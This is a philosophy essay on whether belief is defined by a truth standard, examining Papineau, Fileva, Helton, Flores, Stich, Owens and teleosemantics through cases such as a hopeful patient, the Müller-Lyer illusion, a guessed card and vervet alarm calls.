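Papineau says that doctors have a moral duty to find out which treatments work, just as drivers have a moral duty to drive carefully. But nobody infers from the drivers' duty that there is a special automotive kind of "ought", and he sees no more need for a special kind for belief. If there were one, John would have to weigh it against his peace of mind. Papineau asks how serious an offence an unchecked belief would have to be to outweigh a given amount of distress. He finds no sensible answer once moral and personal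 reasons for avoiding error are set aside.

He accepts that John's belief is unjustified but denies that this implies any "ought". For example, saving her queen may be a chess player's best move, but it doesn't follow that she ought to make it if she doesn't care about the game and winning would badly upset her opponent. When people call a move good or a belief unjustified, they presuppose that winning, or avoiding error, is worth something in that case.

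Normativists object that without the norm there would be no beliefs to evaluate. Papineau asks what it means for the norm to govern belief. If it means only that believers ought to pursue the truth, he can agree, since they might always have moral or personal reasons to. If the normativist adds that this "ought" is unlike any other, she has merely restated her position. She might mean instead that believers have to be sensitive to the norm, as chess players have to know the rules and be inclined to follow them. In response, Papineau imagines "schmelievers", whose states arise from perception and guide action just as beliefs do, but who have no general requirement that these states be true. He sees nothing wrong with a schmeliever's false opinion if nothing of moral, personal or aesthetic value depends on it.

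Unlike John, who has avoided the evidence, Irene has it and doesn't follow it. Papineau allows, for the sake of argument, that people can't help being sensitive to a rule like "match your beliefs to the evidence you currently possess", although self-deceivers break it. But he says it doesn't follow that they ought to obey the rule. People also can't help blinking when something flies towards their eyes, and that doesn't mean they ought to blink, especially if they would win a bet by not blinking. He could still criticise Irene for practical reasons. If her certainty leads her to spend money that her children will need, she has a moral reason to accept the figures.

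Jonathan Adler and Michael Hicks reply to Papineau that other people may always ask a believer for her reasons, and that she can't acceptably answer that she has none. Fileva discusses this reply in *What Does Belief Have to Do with Truth?* and responds with a case close to Irene's. A gravely ill woman believes she will recover, partly because she wants to and partly because she thinks confidence will help. Her friends should not press her for evidence, and if she became too gloomy, her doctor or her mother might even have to persuade her that she will recover. The defender of the norm can say that this is a matter of kindness and has nothing to do with whether her belief meets the norm.

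Fileva also denies that the belief is irrational. She thinks evidence constrains belief as law constrains action. Someone who goes for a walk stays within the law, but doesn't walk in order to obey it. Likewise, her patient can rationally believe that she will recover, but not that she already has. Fileva admits that the belief falls short of an epistemic ideal. She compares it to buying a coffee instead of giving the money to charity, which is permissible though not ideal.

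Irene knows her chances of recovery, so she might have to think, "I will recover, but my evidence suggests that I won't." This sounds like G. E. Moore's paradoxical sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe it." Fileva answers that such a state can be reasonable when an impression is strong enough. In *The Brothers Karamazov*, a boy lies between the rails after checking that a train will pass safely above him, and faints when it does. It would be harsh to call him irrational for still having some doubt after measuring. Irene's state is harder to defend, because her impression comes from a wish, while the boy's comes from a real train passing over him.

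If Fileva is right, Irene is permitted to hold her belief without aiming at truth, but that permission doesn't make the belief correct if she dies. Fileva herself says that false beliefs strike people as defective in a way that unsatisfied desires don't. Her argument is therefore a stronger objection to truth as the aim of belief than to truth as its standard of correctness.

### How far evidence must be able to move her

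Perhaps beliefs differ from other states in that evidence can change them. In *The Revisability View of Belief*, Helton requires that if a person is aware of sufficiently strong evidence against one of her beliefs, there is some possible situation, with her psychological mechanisms as they are, in which she rationally revises the belief in response. Becoming less confident counts as revising it, but losing it through a blow to the head doesn't. Evidence need not have produced the belief, and the person need not actually revise it.

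Helton argues from a norm to a fact about minds:

1. If a person has strong evidence against a belief, she is under a rational obligation to revise it. Other obligations may outweigh this one, but they don't remove it.
2. Nobody is under a rational obligation to do what her mind is incapable of doing. Someone who reads no Mandarin, for example, has no obligation to notice that a Mandarin text contradicts its English translation.
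3. So every belief is capable of revision.

Flores reaches a similar conclusion without the first step, which she rejects because she thinks animals have beliefs but no such obligations. She starts from what people need the concept of belief for. They need it partly to pick out the attitudes they can change by offering evidence, so she holds that a believer must have the capacity to respond to evidence rationally. Caterpillars, by contrast, can't adjust to new information. They climb trees by heading for the light, so if someone puts a lamp at the foot of the tree, they climb down and starve.

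Both philosophers hold that other factors can mask a capacity without removing it, as padding can keep a fragile glass from breaking. Strong emotion can mask a capacity in this way. Helton describes an experiment on confirmation bias in which people said whether they favoured using medicines to improve normal abilities, and then chose one of eight arguments to read. Most chose an argument on their own side, and their views hardly changed. In a variant, the experimenters encouraged people to read an argument from the other side, and their views became more moderate. The participants had been able to revise their views all along. But they had much less at stake than Irene, so the result shows only that a masked capacity can explain stubbornness.

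Suppose a new scan shows that Irene's illness has spread, and her doctor says nobody has recovered at this stage. If she breaks down and cancels the holiday, her state has the capacity that Helton and Flores require, and it may well have it even if she skips the appointment instead. Flores notes that people with clinical delusions work hard to avoid counter-evidence, which would be pointless if the evidence couldn't affect them. Some also give up their delusions in cognitive behavioural therapy. Flores therefore counts delusions as beliefs, and wishful confidence like Irene's should be an easier case.

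Irene might also hear the news and remain just as sure. Helton would then ask whether Irene's confidence would weaken if her fear lifted. If it would, the fear is masking a capacity to revise that she still has, and she has a belief. But if the confidence consists partly in the comfort, so that she couldn't have it without that feeling, no evidence could change it, and Helton would say that it isn't a belief. Helton points out that this would be hard to test directly, for practical and ethical reasons.

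This condition separates Irene from someone who merely imagines. Flores describes a teacher who pictures herself on a tropical holiday while she marks papers at home. She can see that she is at home and believes it, but she goes on imagining the holiday. Flores can also account for the man in Sinhababu's example, who lets himself imagine that someone loves him only when she does love him. His imagining follows the evidence because he wants it to, and would stop following it if he lost interest in his rule. Belief responds to evidence without such a decision.

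The condition does not make truth the standard of correctness for belief. Flores thinks the capacity has a function, so a belief succeeds when it responds rationally to evidence. By that measure, Irene's belief fails even if she recovers. If another patient is confident of recovering because he was correctly told that 95 in 100 do, his belief succeeds even if he dies. Helton also distinguishes her view from the claim that belief aims at truth. Beliefs might be capable of revision because people aim at consistency, or at views accurate enough to act on.

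Both philosophers have trouble with states that nothing could revise. Helton imagines a woman who learns that the local farmers' market is on Fridays and then suffers a small brain lesion that leaves her unable to change her mind about it. The market moves to Sundays. She sees the flyers and her friends tell her repeatedly, but she still turns up every Friday with her bags and shopping list. According to Helton, she no longer believes that the market is on Fridays, but may be in a state of assumption, pretence or delusion. Helton argues that guiding action, supporting inferences and prompting sincere assertion are each insufficient for belief, since other states can do each of these things, but this doesn't show that they are insufficient together. To show that guiding action is insufficient, she also uses Velleman's example of a child pretending to be an elephant, so O'Brien's and Van Leeuwen's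 objections to it apply here too. The woman isn't pretending, and it seems more natural to say that she has a belief she can't correct.

### Belief by role

If Papineau is right and Helton's condition is too strict, we must distinguish believing from imagining by differences in what the two states do, like those Sinhababu listed. Suppose Irene shares a ward with Paul, who has heard the same figure and often pictures himself walking in the hills next summer. The picture cheers him up, but he has put his affairs in order and booked nothing. When Irene decides what to pay for and what to tell her family, she relies on the thought that she will recover. Papineau's schmelievers could distinguish Irene's belief from Paul's imagining as easily as anyone else could, without applying a norm of truth to either.

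The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls accounts of this sort "minimalist". David Armstrong, for example, held that a belief differs from a mere thought in that it can move someone to act when she has a suitable desire. The standard objection, again from Velleman, is that supposing and pretending have the same effects, and the same replies apply. Hamid Vahid proposes instead that to believe something is to regard it as true for its own sake, whereas people suppose things for the sake of an argument. Irene is an awkward case for him because comfort explains why she regards her recovery as certain, though she doesn't regard it as certain in order to be comforted.

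A critic might deny that Irene's state plays the full role of a belief. Fileva considers the objection that someone who believes there is popcorn on the table is baffled to find none, whereas a gravely ill person who has told herself she will live is not astonished to learn that she is dying. Fileva answers that some patients do convince themselves. Fileva adds that a film can move people to tears but the effect soon fades, while a real belief in recovery can lift a patient's mood for much longer. What Irene says to her friends is not enough to settle whether she has convinced herself.

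Her behaviour may also be mixed. She might pay for the holiday and take out cancellation insurance, or talk cheerfully about next year and quietly write to an estranged brother. For Flores, she still either believes that she will recover or doesn't, because she either has the capacity to respond to evidence or lacks it, even if nobody can tell which. Someone who defines belief by its role can say that Irene believes it in some respects and not in others, and that there is nothing further to find out.

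## The Müller-Lyer lines: a truth standard without belief

The Müller-Lyer illusion is a test case for the sufficiency claim, that any representational state with a truth standard is a belief. Suppose Ruth is looking at two horizontal lines, one above the other. The upper line has fins at its ends that open outwards, and the lower line has arrowheads. The upper line looks longer. Ruth measures both lines and finds that they are the same length. She now believes that they are equal, but the upper line still looks longer.

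### Whether an experience can be inaccurate

Ruth's experience represents the upper line as longer, and it keeps this content even though it is false. Many philosophers also think that an experience is itself accurate or inaccurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* compares experiences with beliefs in this way and contrasts them with desires, which may have false contents without being inaccurate. People's judgements about particular experiences support this view. If a red fish looks blue to someone, her experience seems inaccurate whatever she goes on to think about the fish. The fact that experiences mislead people doesn't establish the view, because a car in the drive may mislead someone into thinking that her neighbour is home without being inaccurate itself.

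The inaccuracy must also make the experience defective, which it wouldn't do if Ruth were only imagining the upper line as longer. Vision's function is to show what is there, and here it hasn't done so. Her visual system need not be damaged. On one explanation of the illusion, it is applying a rule about size and distance that usually gives the right result. Similarly, a careful person who relies on misleading evidence can form a false belief.

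Naïve realists, who hold that the things a person sees are literally part of her experience, may reject this description. Charles Travis argues that experiences are neither accurate nor inaccurate, and that errors arise only when the viewer takes what she sees in a certain way. If you see Sid and Pia touch hands at dinner and wrongly take them to be having an affair, the mistake is in how you take what you see. Millar discusses a similar account in *Naïve Realism and Illusion*, on which an illusion prevents the viewer from perceiving properties she would ordinarily perceive, and she then makes a mistaken judgement. This fits Ruth before she measured the lines. Afterwards she judges them correctly, but there still seems to be something wrong with how they look to her. A naïve realist might reply that the lines really do have an unusual look. If so, her experience has no truth standard and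 can't be a counterexample to sufficiency. But most recent work on perception assumes that experiences can be inaccurate, and on that assumption Ruth's experience is a good candidate for a counterexample.

### What the experience lacks

The ruler changed what Ruth believes about the lines but didn't correct how they look to her. Helton and Flores require beliefs to be capable of responding to evidence, and her experience seems to lack that capacity. But the illusion's persistence doesn't show that nothing she learns could affect what she sees. Edward (2011) argues in *Theory-Laden Experience and Illusions* that accepting a theory might change an experience without making the illusion go away.

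Ruth also doesn't reason from the experience. She knows that if the upper line were longer than the lower one, it would stick out beyond a ten-centimetre strip of card. The upper line looks longer, but she doesn't conclude that it would stick out. She doesn't act on the experience, either. If someone asks her to cover each line with tape, she cuts two pieces of the same length.

Because the experience lacks all three features, the case doesn't show which of them a belief needs. Helton's woman with the brain lesion seems to believe that the market is on Fridays, though nothing can change her mind. If she does believe this, resistance to evidence can't be the only reason Ruth's experience isn't a belief.

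### Perception as a kind of belief

Some philosophers deny that this is a counterexample because they think perceiving is a kind of believing. On the simplest version of this view, to have an experience is to acquire a belief through the senses. The standard objection is that Ruth does not come to believe that the upper line is longer. David Armstrong answered in 1968 that people in her position may still half-believe that things are as they look, or be inclined to believe it. He described such an inclination as "a belief that is held in check by a stronger belief", in a passage that Byrne quotes in *The Epistemic Significance of Experience*.

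Ruth may not even feel inclined to believe that the lines differ in length. Armstrong's fallback for such cases was that she would have acquired the belief if she hadn't had other beliefs about the lines. *In Defence of David Armstrong's Materialist Theory of Perception* is sympathetic to him but points out that if a stronger contrary belief stops her from forming this one, she doesn't have it, even as a belief held in check. Armstrong's conditional may well be true of Ruth, but if nothing more is true of her, she has an experience with a truth standard and no belief with the same content.

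George Pitcher's version has the same consequence, since he identified experiences with dispositions to form beliefs, and someone can be disposed to believe something without yet believing it. Another objection to his version is that someone can have such a disposition without the matching experience. A deaf woman might be disposed to believe that music is playing next door because a friend told her so, without seeming to hear any.

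Glüer instead changes the content of Ruth's experience. On her view, the experience is a belief about how the lines look, which doesn't conflict with Ruth's belief that they are equal. But the upper line does look longer, so the belief about looks would be true, and it becomes hard to say what is inaccurate about the experience.

Byrne accepts the conflict. He holds that experiencing the upper line as longer involves believing that it is longer, even for someone who has measured it. He suggests that some animals can't help believing what they perceive. He thinks humans probably inherited the same kind of perception and evolved a way of inhibiting the beliefs that come with it.

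Quilty-Dunn, in *Believing in Perceiving*, explains in more detail how such a belief might survive. His example is a photograph of an Ames room, a trick room in which a woman looks nearly twice as tall as a man who is standing farther away. According to Quilty-Dunn, a viewer who learns this still believes that the woman is taller, but doesn't endorse the belief. On his account, perception produces beliefs automatically, without a prior check against the person's other beliefs. An animal that stopped to consider whether a tiger was likely to be there would be at greater risk of being eaten. A separate mechanism of endorsement then determines which beliefs the person is willing to assert and defend.

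This may seem to stretch the word "belief". Quilty-Dunn replies that psychological states are defined by what they are disposed to do, and that other states can keep a disposition from showing. For example, someone who wants to die and believes that jumping off a building would kill him may still not jump. Quilty-Dunn adds that known illusions may affect people more than they notice. A realistic tiger in virtual reality can frighten someone who knows it isn't there. Gilbert and colleagues found in 1993 that people whose attention was overloaded drew inferences from statements they had been told were false, though nobody seems to have tested this with visual illusions. Quilty-Dunn proposes measuring whether people are slower to reject a sentence that describes what an illusion shows. A delay would be weak evidence, because a misleading appearance might slow people down without being a belief.

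He also describes a clearer difference between a perceptual belief and a mere appearance. If Ruth has a perceptual belief that the upper line is longer, that belief can combine directly with her belief about the strip of card to produce the conclusion that the line would stick out. A mere appearance would first have to produce another state that could serve as a premise. Experiments might in principle detect this extra step.

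If Quilty-Dunn is right, Ruth has a belief, and her case no longer refutes the sufficiency claim. But he counts her state as a belief because it is disposed to enter into reasoning and action. His argument doesn't rely on the state's truth standard, so it does little to help someone who wants to *define* belief by that standard.

### States that come before belief

Before the lines look any way to Ruth, her visual system has registered edges, contrasts and differences between the images in her two eyes. Béla Julesz showed that differences between the images are enough to produce an impression of depth. He presented each eye with a 100-by-100 grid of random black and white dots. People saw no depth when both eyes received the same pattern, but when he shifted a section of one copy sideways, that section seemed to stand in front of or behind the rest.

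Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, supposes that somewhere in this process a state represents a dot on the left retina as slightly nearer the nose than the corresponding dot on the right. If the left dot is not nearer, the state has failed at its function, so it has a truth standard in the weak, functional sense. Yet hardly anyone would say that the viewer believes anything about dots on her retinas. Stich calls such states "subdoxastic", meaning that they help cause beliefs but are not beliefs.

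He gives two reasons for the distinction. People can normally report what they believe and become conscious of it, whereas Julesz's viewers could say only that some dots looked nearer. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", because almost any belief can help lead to almost any other when combined with suitable further beliefs. Suppose an engineer tells a viewer that the projector needs repair if the dot is displaced. If she *believes* that the dot is displaced, perhaps from reading an instrument, she can conclude that the projector needs repair. She can't draw that conclusion from the state in her visual system. That state can lead only to a narrow range of beliefs, mostly about depth, and probably none of her beliefs can produce it by inference.

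Another of Stich's examples separates the two reasons. Eckhard Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a face, one retouched to enlarge the pupils. The men found the retouched face more attractive but couldn't say why. Their lack of awareness doesn't rule out a belief, because some of them might have noticed the pupils if asked, and people are unaware of most of their beliefs at any given time. Stich relies more on inference. A man who noticed that the earlobes were also larger in one photograph would not conclude that several features were larger unless he first formed a conscious belief about the pupils.

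Gilbert Harman had argued for a broader use of "belief". He thought perception involves inference all the way back to the stimulation of the retina, and that whatever serves as data for an inference is in some sense believed. Stich grants that visual processing may involve inference but concludes that states other than beliefs can take part in it. The disagreement is only partly about words. Even if we called every stage of visual processing a belief, the states that people can report and use in reasoning of all kinds would still differ psychologically from the rest, and we would need a new name for them.

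How much integration a belief needs is less clear. A later essay, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes someone who is disposed to judge that a certain rule of grammar holds, and who believes that if it holds then Chomsky is mistaken, but who isn't disposed to conclude that he is mistaken. She might well believe that the rule holds and reason badly from it. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues more generally that the states people express in words meet standards such as integration and sensitivity to evidence only imperfectly, while states that show up only in behaviour meet them better than philosophers suppose. A sensible requirement would therefore allow some gaps in integration but still exclude the state in Julesz's viewers, which is confined to one task. The same question arises about language models, because finding information in a model's activations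 doesn't show how widely the model can use it.

### A guess about a card

Leo's friend puts a playing card face down and offers him £100 if he can name it. Leo guesses the queen of hearts. If the card is the four of clubs, his guess is wrong and has therefore failed as a guess. Owens (2003), in *Does belief have an aim?*, argues that guessing aims at truth more literally than believing does, because anyone who isn't trying to get the answer right isn't really guessing. Yet Leo doesn't believe that the card is the queen of hearts. He knows it could be any of 51 other cards, so he believes his guess is probably wrong.

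The guesser responds to evidence. If he glimpses a black corner, he will change his answer to a spade or a club. He also can't guess just anything for money. Owens imagines someone offering him a million dollars to guess that he is exactly seven feet tall. He could say the words, but not as an attempt to get the answer right, because he knows roughly what height he is likely to be. A state can therefore have a truth standard and respond to evidence without being a belief.

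Owens says the difference is that a believer takes the aim of truth to have been achieved, whereas a guesser only guesses that it has. This is right about Leo, but it can't be part of a definition of belief, because taking the aim to have been achieved is itself a belief. A definition could refer instead to what Leo does with his guess. He names the card and hopes to win, but he doesn't order an expensive dinner in expectation of the £100, whereas Irene paid for a holiday.

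Some philosophers think guessing and believing are more closely related than this suggests. In *Good Guesses*, Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) argue that guessers trade accuracy against informativeness, and they build a theory of belief on this idea. "It isn't the queen of hearts" would be a very safe answer for Leo, but it would tell his friend very little. In *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*, Holguín develops a theory of thinking that something is so, which is also a theory of belief if thinking and believing are the same. These proposals may show that some beliefs are much like guesses, but they don't make it plausible that Leo believes something he considers very unlikely.

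A defender of the truth standard might look for a stricter standard that doesn't apply to guesses. *A Limitation on the Agency Involved in Judgment* explains Ernest Sosa's view that someone who makes a judgement aims to get things right through competence, which is why people with weak evidence will guess but won't judge. If Leo named the right card, it would be by luck. But the stricter standard doesn't obviously exclude perception. Ruth sees two ordinary lines accurately because her visual system is competent, and her experience of the Müller-Lyer lines fails to meet that standard.

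Excluding guesses because they are acts would not help either, since Ruth's experience is a state that lasts as long as she looks. A normativist does better to claim only that a truth standard is necessary for belief, not that it is sufficient. Raleigh, in *Belief Norms and Blindspots*, defends a truth norm as part of what belief is and applies a similar approach to guessing, so he need not treat the norm as unique to belief.

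### Conditions to add to the truth standard

Anyone who defines belief partly by a truth standard then has to say what else a belief needs. The state in Julesz's viewers affects behaviour, since it helps people judge how far to reach, so the definition must exclude it by requiring that a belief be available for inference on many subjects. To exclude Leo's guess, the definition must require that a person rely on the content when acting outside the game or task that prompted the state. Both conditions must allow exceptions, because people sometimes miss obvious conclusions from their ordinary beliefs or fail to act on what they know.

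Response to evidence is a natural third condition for belief, and it explains a striking difference between Ruth's experience and her belief. But it distinguishes belief from other states less well than the other two conditions do. Leo's guess responds to evidence but isn't a belief, and the woman with the lesion seems to have a belief that doesn't respond to evidence, unless Helton is right about her.

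A functionalist can accept all these conditions and ask why belief also needs a truth standard. She and the normativist would still disagree about cases like Papineau's schmelievers, whose states do everything that beliefs do but are not subject to a norm of truth.

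## A monkey's alarm call: a standard that comes from natural selection

Ruth's experience of the Müller-Lyer lines seems defective because vision has the function of showing what is there, and here it fails. Nobody gave vision that function, but in *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) explains how natural selection alone could provide such a standard, introducing the idea with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys.

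Vervets in Kenya have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler reported in 1980 that vervets respond to the leopard call by running into the trees, to the eagle call by looking up and to the snake call by looking down. Suppose a vervet hears an antelope in the undergrowth and gives the leopard call. The troop runs into the trees, but there is no leopard. The call seems to have been a mistake, although no monkey has broken a rule.

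### From response to content

Papineau defends teleosemantics, the theory that a representation's content depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. Using terms from Ruth Millikan, he would explain the content of the leopard call as follows:

1. The **producer** is the monkey that calls.
2. The **consumers** are the monkeys that hear the call.
3. Their **response** is to run into the trees.
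4. The response has an **end**, which is to keep them from being eaten. Natural selection preserved the response because it often enough achieved this.
5. The response achieves its end, in the way that explains its selection, only under a certain **condition**, namely that there is a leopard nearby.

The condition in the last step is the content of the call. If there is no leopard, the call misrepresents the situation.

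On this account, what the hearers do determines what the call represents, whatever prompted the caller. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that no call could be false on a cruder theory, in which the call represents whatever causes it. If antelopes sometimes caused the call, it would mean "leopard or antelope", and a call prompted by an antelope would be true.

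The theory also avoids a regress. An English sentence has its meaning because English speakers associate it with certain thoughts, but if those thoughts needed interpreting by further thoughts, the explanation would never end. The vervets interpret the call by climbing a tree, which doesn't require a further thought. Papineau adds that the producer and consumer can be parts of one animal. If a monkey's visual system produces a certain brain state and its motor system responds by making the monkey climb a tree, that brain state represents a leopard in the same way as the call does.

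The call can fail to perform its function, as the magnets in Dretske's bacteria can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of teleosemantics regard functional standards as descriptive. The leopard call therefore has a truth standard only in the weak sense, which implies no "ought".

### What exactly a false call gets wrong

Running into the trees might also protect vervets from other predators that hunt on the ground. If so, the call might mean "ground predator" rather than "leopard", and a call prompted by one of those predators would be true. The theory therefore has to specify a call's content fairly precisely to determine when the call is false.

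Jerry Fodor raised this problem with frogs, which snap their tongues at insects and at any other small, black, moving thing. If the state that triggers the snap means "small, black, moving thing", a frog that snaps at a speck of dirt has represented the speck correctly. Papineau answers that frogs gain nothing by catching dirt, so the state must represent an insect. But frogs gain nothing from an insect either unless they swallow and digest it, and eventually reproduce. So it might seem just as reasonable to say the state represents food, or even an aid to reproduction.

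Papineau replies that each part of an animal has a job of its own. The heart's job is to pump blood, and it has done that job even if the blood carries no oxygen because the lungs have failed. The frog's prey-catching system has done its job once it has caught an insect, even if the stomach then fails to digest it. The signal belongs to that system, so it represents a flying insect in a certain direction. Karen Neander, from whom Papineau takes this idea of a specific function, concluded that the frog's state represents a small black thing. Even philosophers who agree that function determines content can therefore disagree about whether a particular state is false.

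### If every content brings a truth standard

Teleosemantics makes it seem almost too easy to say which states have a truth standard. The leopard call has its content only because it has a function that it can perform only when that content is true. So a call with false content is defective, and the two senses of "incorrect", false and defective, apply to exactly the same calls.

If all content arose in this way, no state could represent anything without having a truth standard, and Hofweber and colleagues' suggestion that a language model might represent the world without one would be incoherent. But when Daniel, the cook, imagines that he is head chef, his state seems to represent something without having a truth standard.

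Papineau restricts his account to what he calls categorical representations, such as beliefs, perceptions and assertions, which present something as being the case. He sets imaginings and conjectures aside, and says only that an account of them might build on his account of the others. His discussion of new combinations suggests how. A honeybee's dance shows other bees the direction and distance of nectar. A dance may indicate a location that no bee has danced before, but it still has content because selection shaped the whole system of dances. Similarly, Daniel's concepts of a chef and a kitchen might get their content from their use in beliefs that guide his actions, and he could then reuse them in a daydream. The daydream would then have content but not the function of guiding action when that content is true.

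This solution allows a state to represent something without having a truth standard, as long as other states in the same system have one, but it doesn't allow a whole system to represent the world if nothing in it has the function of matching the world. Someone who thinks a network could represent a game board merely in order to predict moves must therefore either find such a function in the network or reject this theory of content.

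### Signals that describe and direct

A person who believes that a leopard is nearby might climb a tree, but she might also reach for her camera or warn a friend, depending on what she wants. Vervets that hear the leopard call don't seem to have this choice. Millikan argued in 1995 that many simple signals describe a situation and direct a response at the same time. She called them "pushmi-pullyu representations", after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. The leopard call is both the detective's record and the shopping list in Anscombe's example. It is false if there is no leopard, and hearers who stay on the ground have not done what it directs.

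Millikan thought such signals were more primitive than states that only describe or only direct. An animal can act on a purely descriptive state only if it can combine that state with a goal. This helps explain why the alarm call isn't a belief, but the call still has a truth standard, because it describes the situation and can be false. It is therefore another counterexample to the claim that any representational state with a truth standard is a belief.

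Frogs provide a similar counterexample. Papineau reports that a frog seems to have no integrated system in which belief-like states serve its desires. One channel of visual information guides its snapping at prey, another its movement around obstacles and a third its escape from looming threats. Damage to the visual system can impair one of these abilities without affecting the others. The state that triggers snapping is false when there is no insect, but the frog can use it only to catch prey. Like the state that registers a dot on the retina in Stich's example, it lacks the wide range of uses that beliefs have.

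Monkeys may well have beliefs too. Papineau describes a thirsty monkey that sets off because it believes there is water in a stream. If a mother who heard the leopard call fetched her infant before climbing, she might have combined information about the leopard and the infant's location. We would then have some reason to say the call had made her believe a leopard was near. The call and the belief would have the same truth standard, and the difference between them would be what she could do with the belief.

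### Accuracy and biological success

Tyler Burge objects to any attempt to derive content from biological function. *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* (Mann and Pain, 2021) quotes his 2010 book, where he says that biological explanations that appeal to function differ in kind from psychological explanations that appeal to accuracy. A biologist can explain why vervets still give the leopard call by comparing the lives it saves with the effort it wastes. A psychologist of vision might explain how a monkey sees an approaching leopard as staying the same size while its image on the retina grows. The psychologist's explanation is about how the monkey gets the size right, whether or not that helps it survive.

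If Burge is right, a call that brings the troop no benefit has failed biologically but hasn't necessarily misrepresented anything, so content is separate from selection. Burge still thinks perceptual systems have a function of representing things accurately, so he doesn't offer perception as an example of representation without a truth standard. He denies only that this function is biological. The disagreement is therefore about where perception's truth standard comes from.

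Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin conclude that states like the frog's have no content. They accept that selection can give a state the function of guiding an animal's responses to certain things around it. But they think a state has content only if it has the function of representing things as being a certain way, and they deny that guiding responses amounts to this.

Mann and Pain agree that a mere correlation, like that between tracks in snow and the animals that made them, is not enough for content. The honeybee's dance is different because selection shaped both the dance and the response to it, giving the dance the function of maintaining a particular correspondence with nectar. When a dance lacks that correspondence, it is false. Mann and Pain think a theory needs nothing more to show that a signal can be true or false. Hutto and Myin also want it to explain how a state can represent the same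 thing in different ways, as a person may think of Venus as the morning star or as the evening star. Mann and Pain reply that Millikan can account for such cases without this further feature.

A truth standard does less to distinguish beliefs from other states if simple signals can have one too. Mann and Pain illustrate tracking signals with a car whose headlights come on when a sensor registers that it is getting dark. The sensor can fail, for instance by turning the lights on at noon. If that failure makes the signal false, then the signal has a truth standard, which comes from engineers rather than natural selection, but nobody would say that the car believes it is night.

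### Creatures without a history

Rosen's example of a world that came into existence fifteen years ago, people included, was a candidate for belief without a truth standard. Donald Davidson's "swampman" raises a similar problem for teleosemantics. Lightning strikes a swamp and by coincidence produces an exact physical copy of a person. Since the copy has no history of selection, none of its states has a function, and the theory implies that it can't represent anything. But it would walk around puddles and answer questions just as a person does.

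Many defenders of teleosemantics accept this result. They compare it to the discovery that whales aren't fish, which also overturned an ordinary way of talking. Papineau prefers to say that the theory concerns what representation actually consists in, just as chemistry concerns what water actually consists in. Imagining water with a different composition doesn't refute chemistry. Likewise, an imaginary swampman doesn't refute teleosemantics, though Papineau concedes that a real one would. He adds that a system as complex and useful as a swampman would never arise by chance.

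This reply is less useful to normativists. Shah and Velleman derive the truth standard from the concept of belief, and Wedgwood says that beliefs have it necessarily. If we can coherently describe a believer whose states have no such standard, that counts against their claims even if no such believer exists. They could appeal to a norm independent of natural selection, but then selection would not explain where the standard comes from.

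Rosen's people are a less clear problem for teleosemantics than swampman, because they have had fifteen years to learn. Papineau holds that learning can produce functions, as genetic selection does. If people in Rosen's world kept some habits of thought because the habits helped them find food or avoid accidents, the resulting states could have functions even though nothing designed their minds. Someone might extend the theory in the same way to a language model that developers reward for true answers.

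### A useful call that is usually false

Alvin Plantinga and Burge have objected that natural selection rewards practical success, not truth. Alarm calls seem to illustrate this, since it may be sensible to raise the alarm even when there is probably no danger.

Suppose that failing to warn the troop about a leopard costs 100 units of fitness, while a false alarm costs 1 unit in wasted effort and a justified alarm costs nothing. A vervet hears a rustle, and the probability that it comes from a leopard is *p*. The expected cost of staying silent is 100*p*, and the expected cost of calling is 1 − *p*. Calling is better when

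100*p* > 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* > 1/101.

So calling is better than staying silent whenever the probability of a leopard is above about 1 in 101. Suppose the probability is 5 in 100. Over 100 such rustles, a monkey that always stays silent misses five leopards, for a total loss of 500. A monkey that always calls gives 95 false alarms, for a total loss of 95. Always calling is therefore much better, even though most of the calls are false.

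Papineau discusses a case like this using the eagle call, without claiming that real vervets behave this way. He argues that it is not a problem for teleosemantics, because a trait need not perform its function often. Nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, but fertilisation is still their function. In the leopard example, 95 of the climbs are wasted effort. Selection preserves the call because of the five times it saves the troop, so the call performs its function only when it is true.

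Papineau's account favours reading the call as "there is a leopard" rather than "there may be a leopard", because climbing helped only on the five occasions when a leopard was present, while the risk was the same on all 100. The weaker reading would make every call true. On the favoured reading, the other 95 calls are false, although the monkeys that gave them were working exactly as selection shaped them to. So a state can be defective without any fault in the mechanism that produced it or in the policy behind it.

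The example also shows an advantage of keeping description separate from direction. A hiker who hears the rustle can believe that there is a 5 per cent chance of a leopard and still climb a tree, because she strongly wants to avoid being eaten. Her belief can be accurate even though her behaviour is cautious. If the leopard call is the vervets' only way to get the troop into the trees, they have to give many false calls to be cautious.

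### Lucky errors and helpful illusions

False beliefs can also lead to success by luck. Papineau's thirsty monkey heads for a stream that it believes has water. The stream has dried up, but the monkey finds a pool on the way and drinks. The belief still hasn't performed its function, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream. Papineau compares it to camouflage that saves an insect without hiding it, because the pattern happens to delight a child whose laughter scares off a hungry bird.

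Beliefs that are useful because they are false are harder to explain. Papineau considers the idea that most mentally healthy people overestimate their social standing, and that this encourages them to be enterprising. He supposes for the sake of argument that encouraging enterprise is the biological purpose of the error. If the function of such a belief is to make low-status people more confident, it performs that function precisely when it is false.

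Papineau answers that a belief can have two functions, just as large earlobes might help with both hearing and regulating temperature. The belief about status may boost confidence, but it also guides people in pursuing whatever they currently want. Someone who wants a $100 prize might enter a popularity contest because she thinks everyone admires her, and she will be disappointed if they don't. Papineau holds that this second function fixes the belief's content, and that the belief needs to be true to perform it.

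The same answer might apply to Irene, the patient who is sure that she will recover. Even if some mechanism in her mind sustains her confidence because it keeps her hopeful, she also relies on that confidence to plan her summer. If she won't recover, the belief may succeed in comforting her but fail as a guide to what to pay for. This answer works only if guiding her plans is also a function of the belief. A state that only comforted her would not get a truth standard in this way.

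### Perception tuned to payoffs

Papineau assumes in all these replies that selection can produce states that match the world. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash (2015), in *The interface theory of perception*, argue that selection generally doesn't produce perceptions that match the world. They compare what we perceive to the icons on a computer desktop. A blue rectangular icon helps someone edit a file, but the file isn't blue or rectangular.

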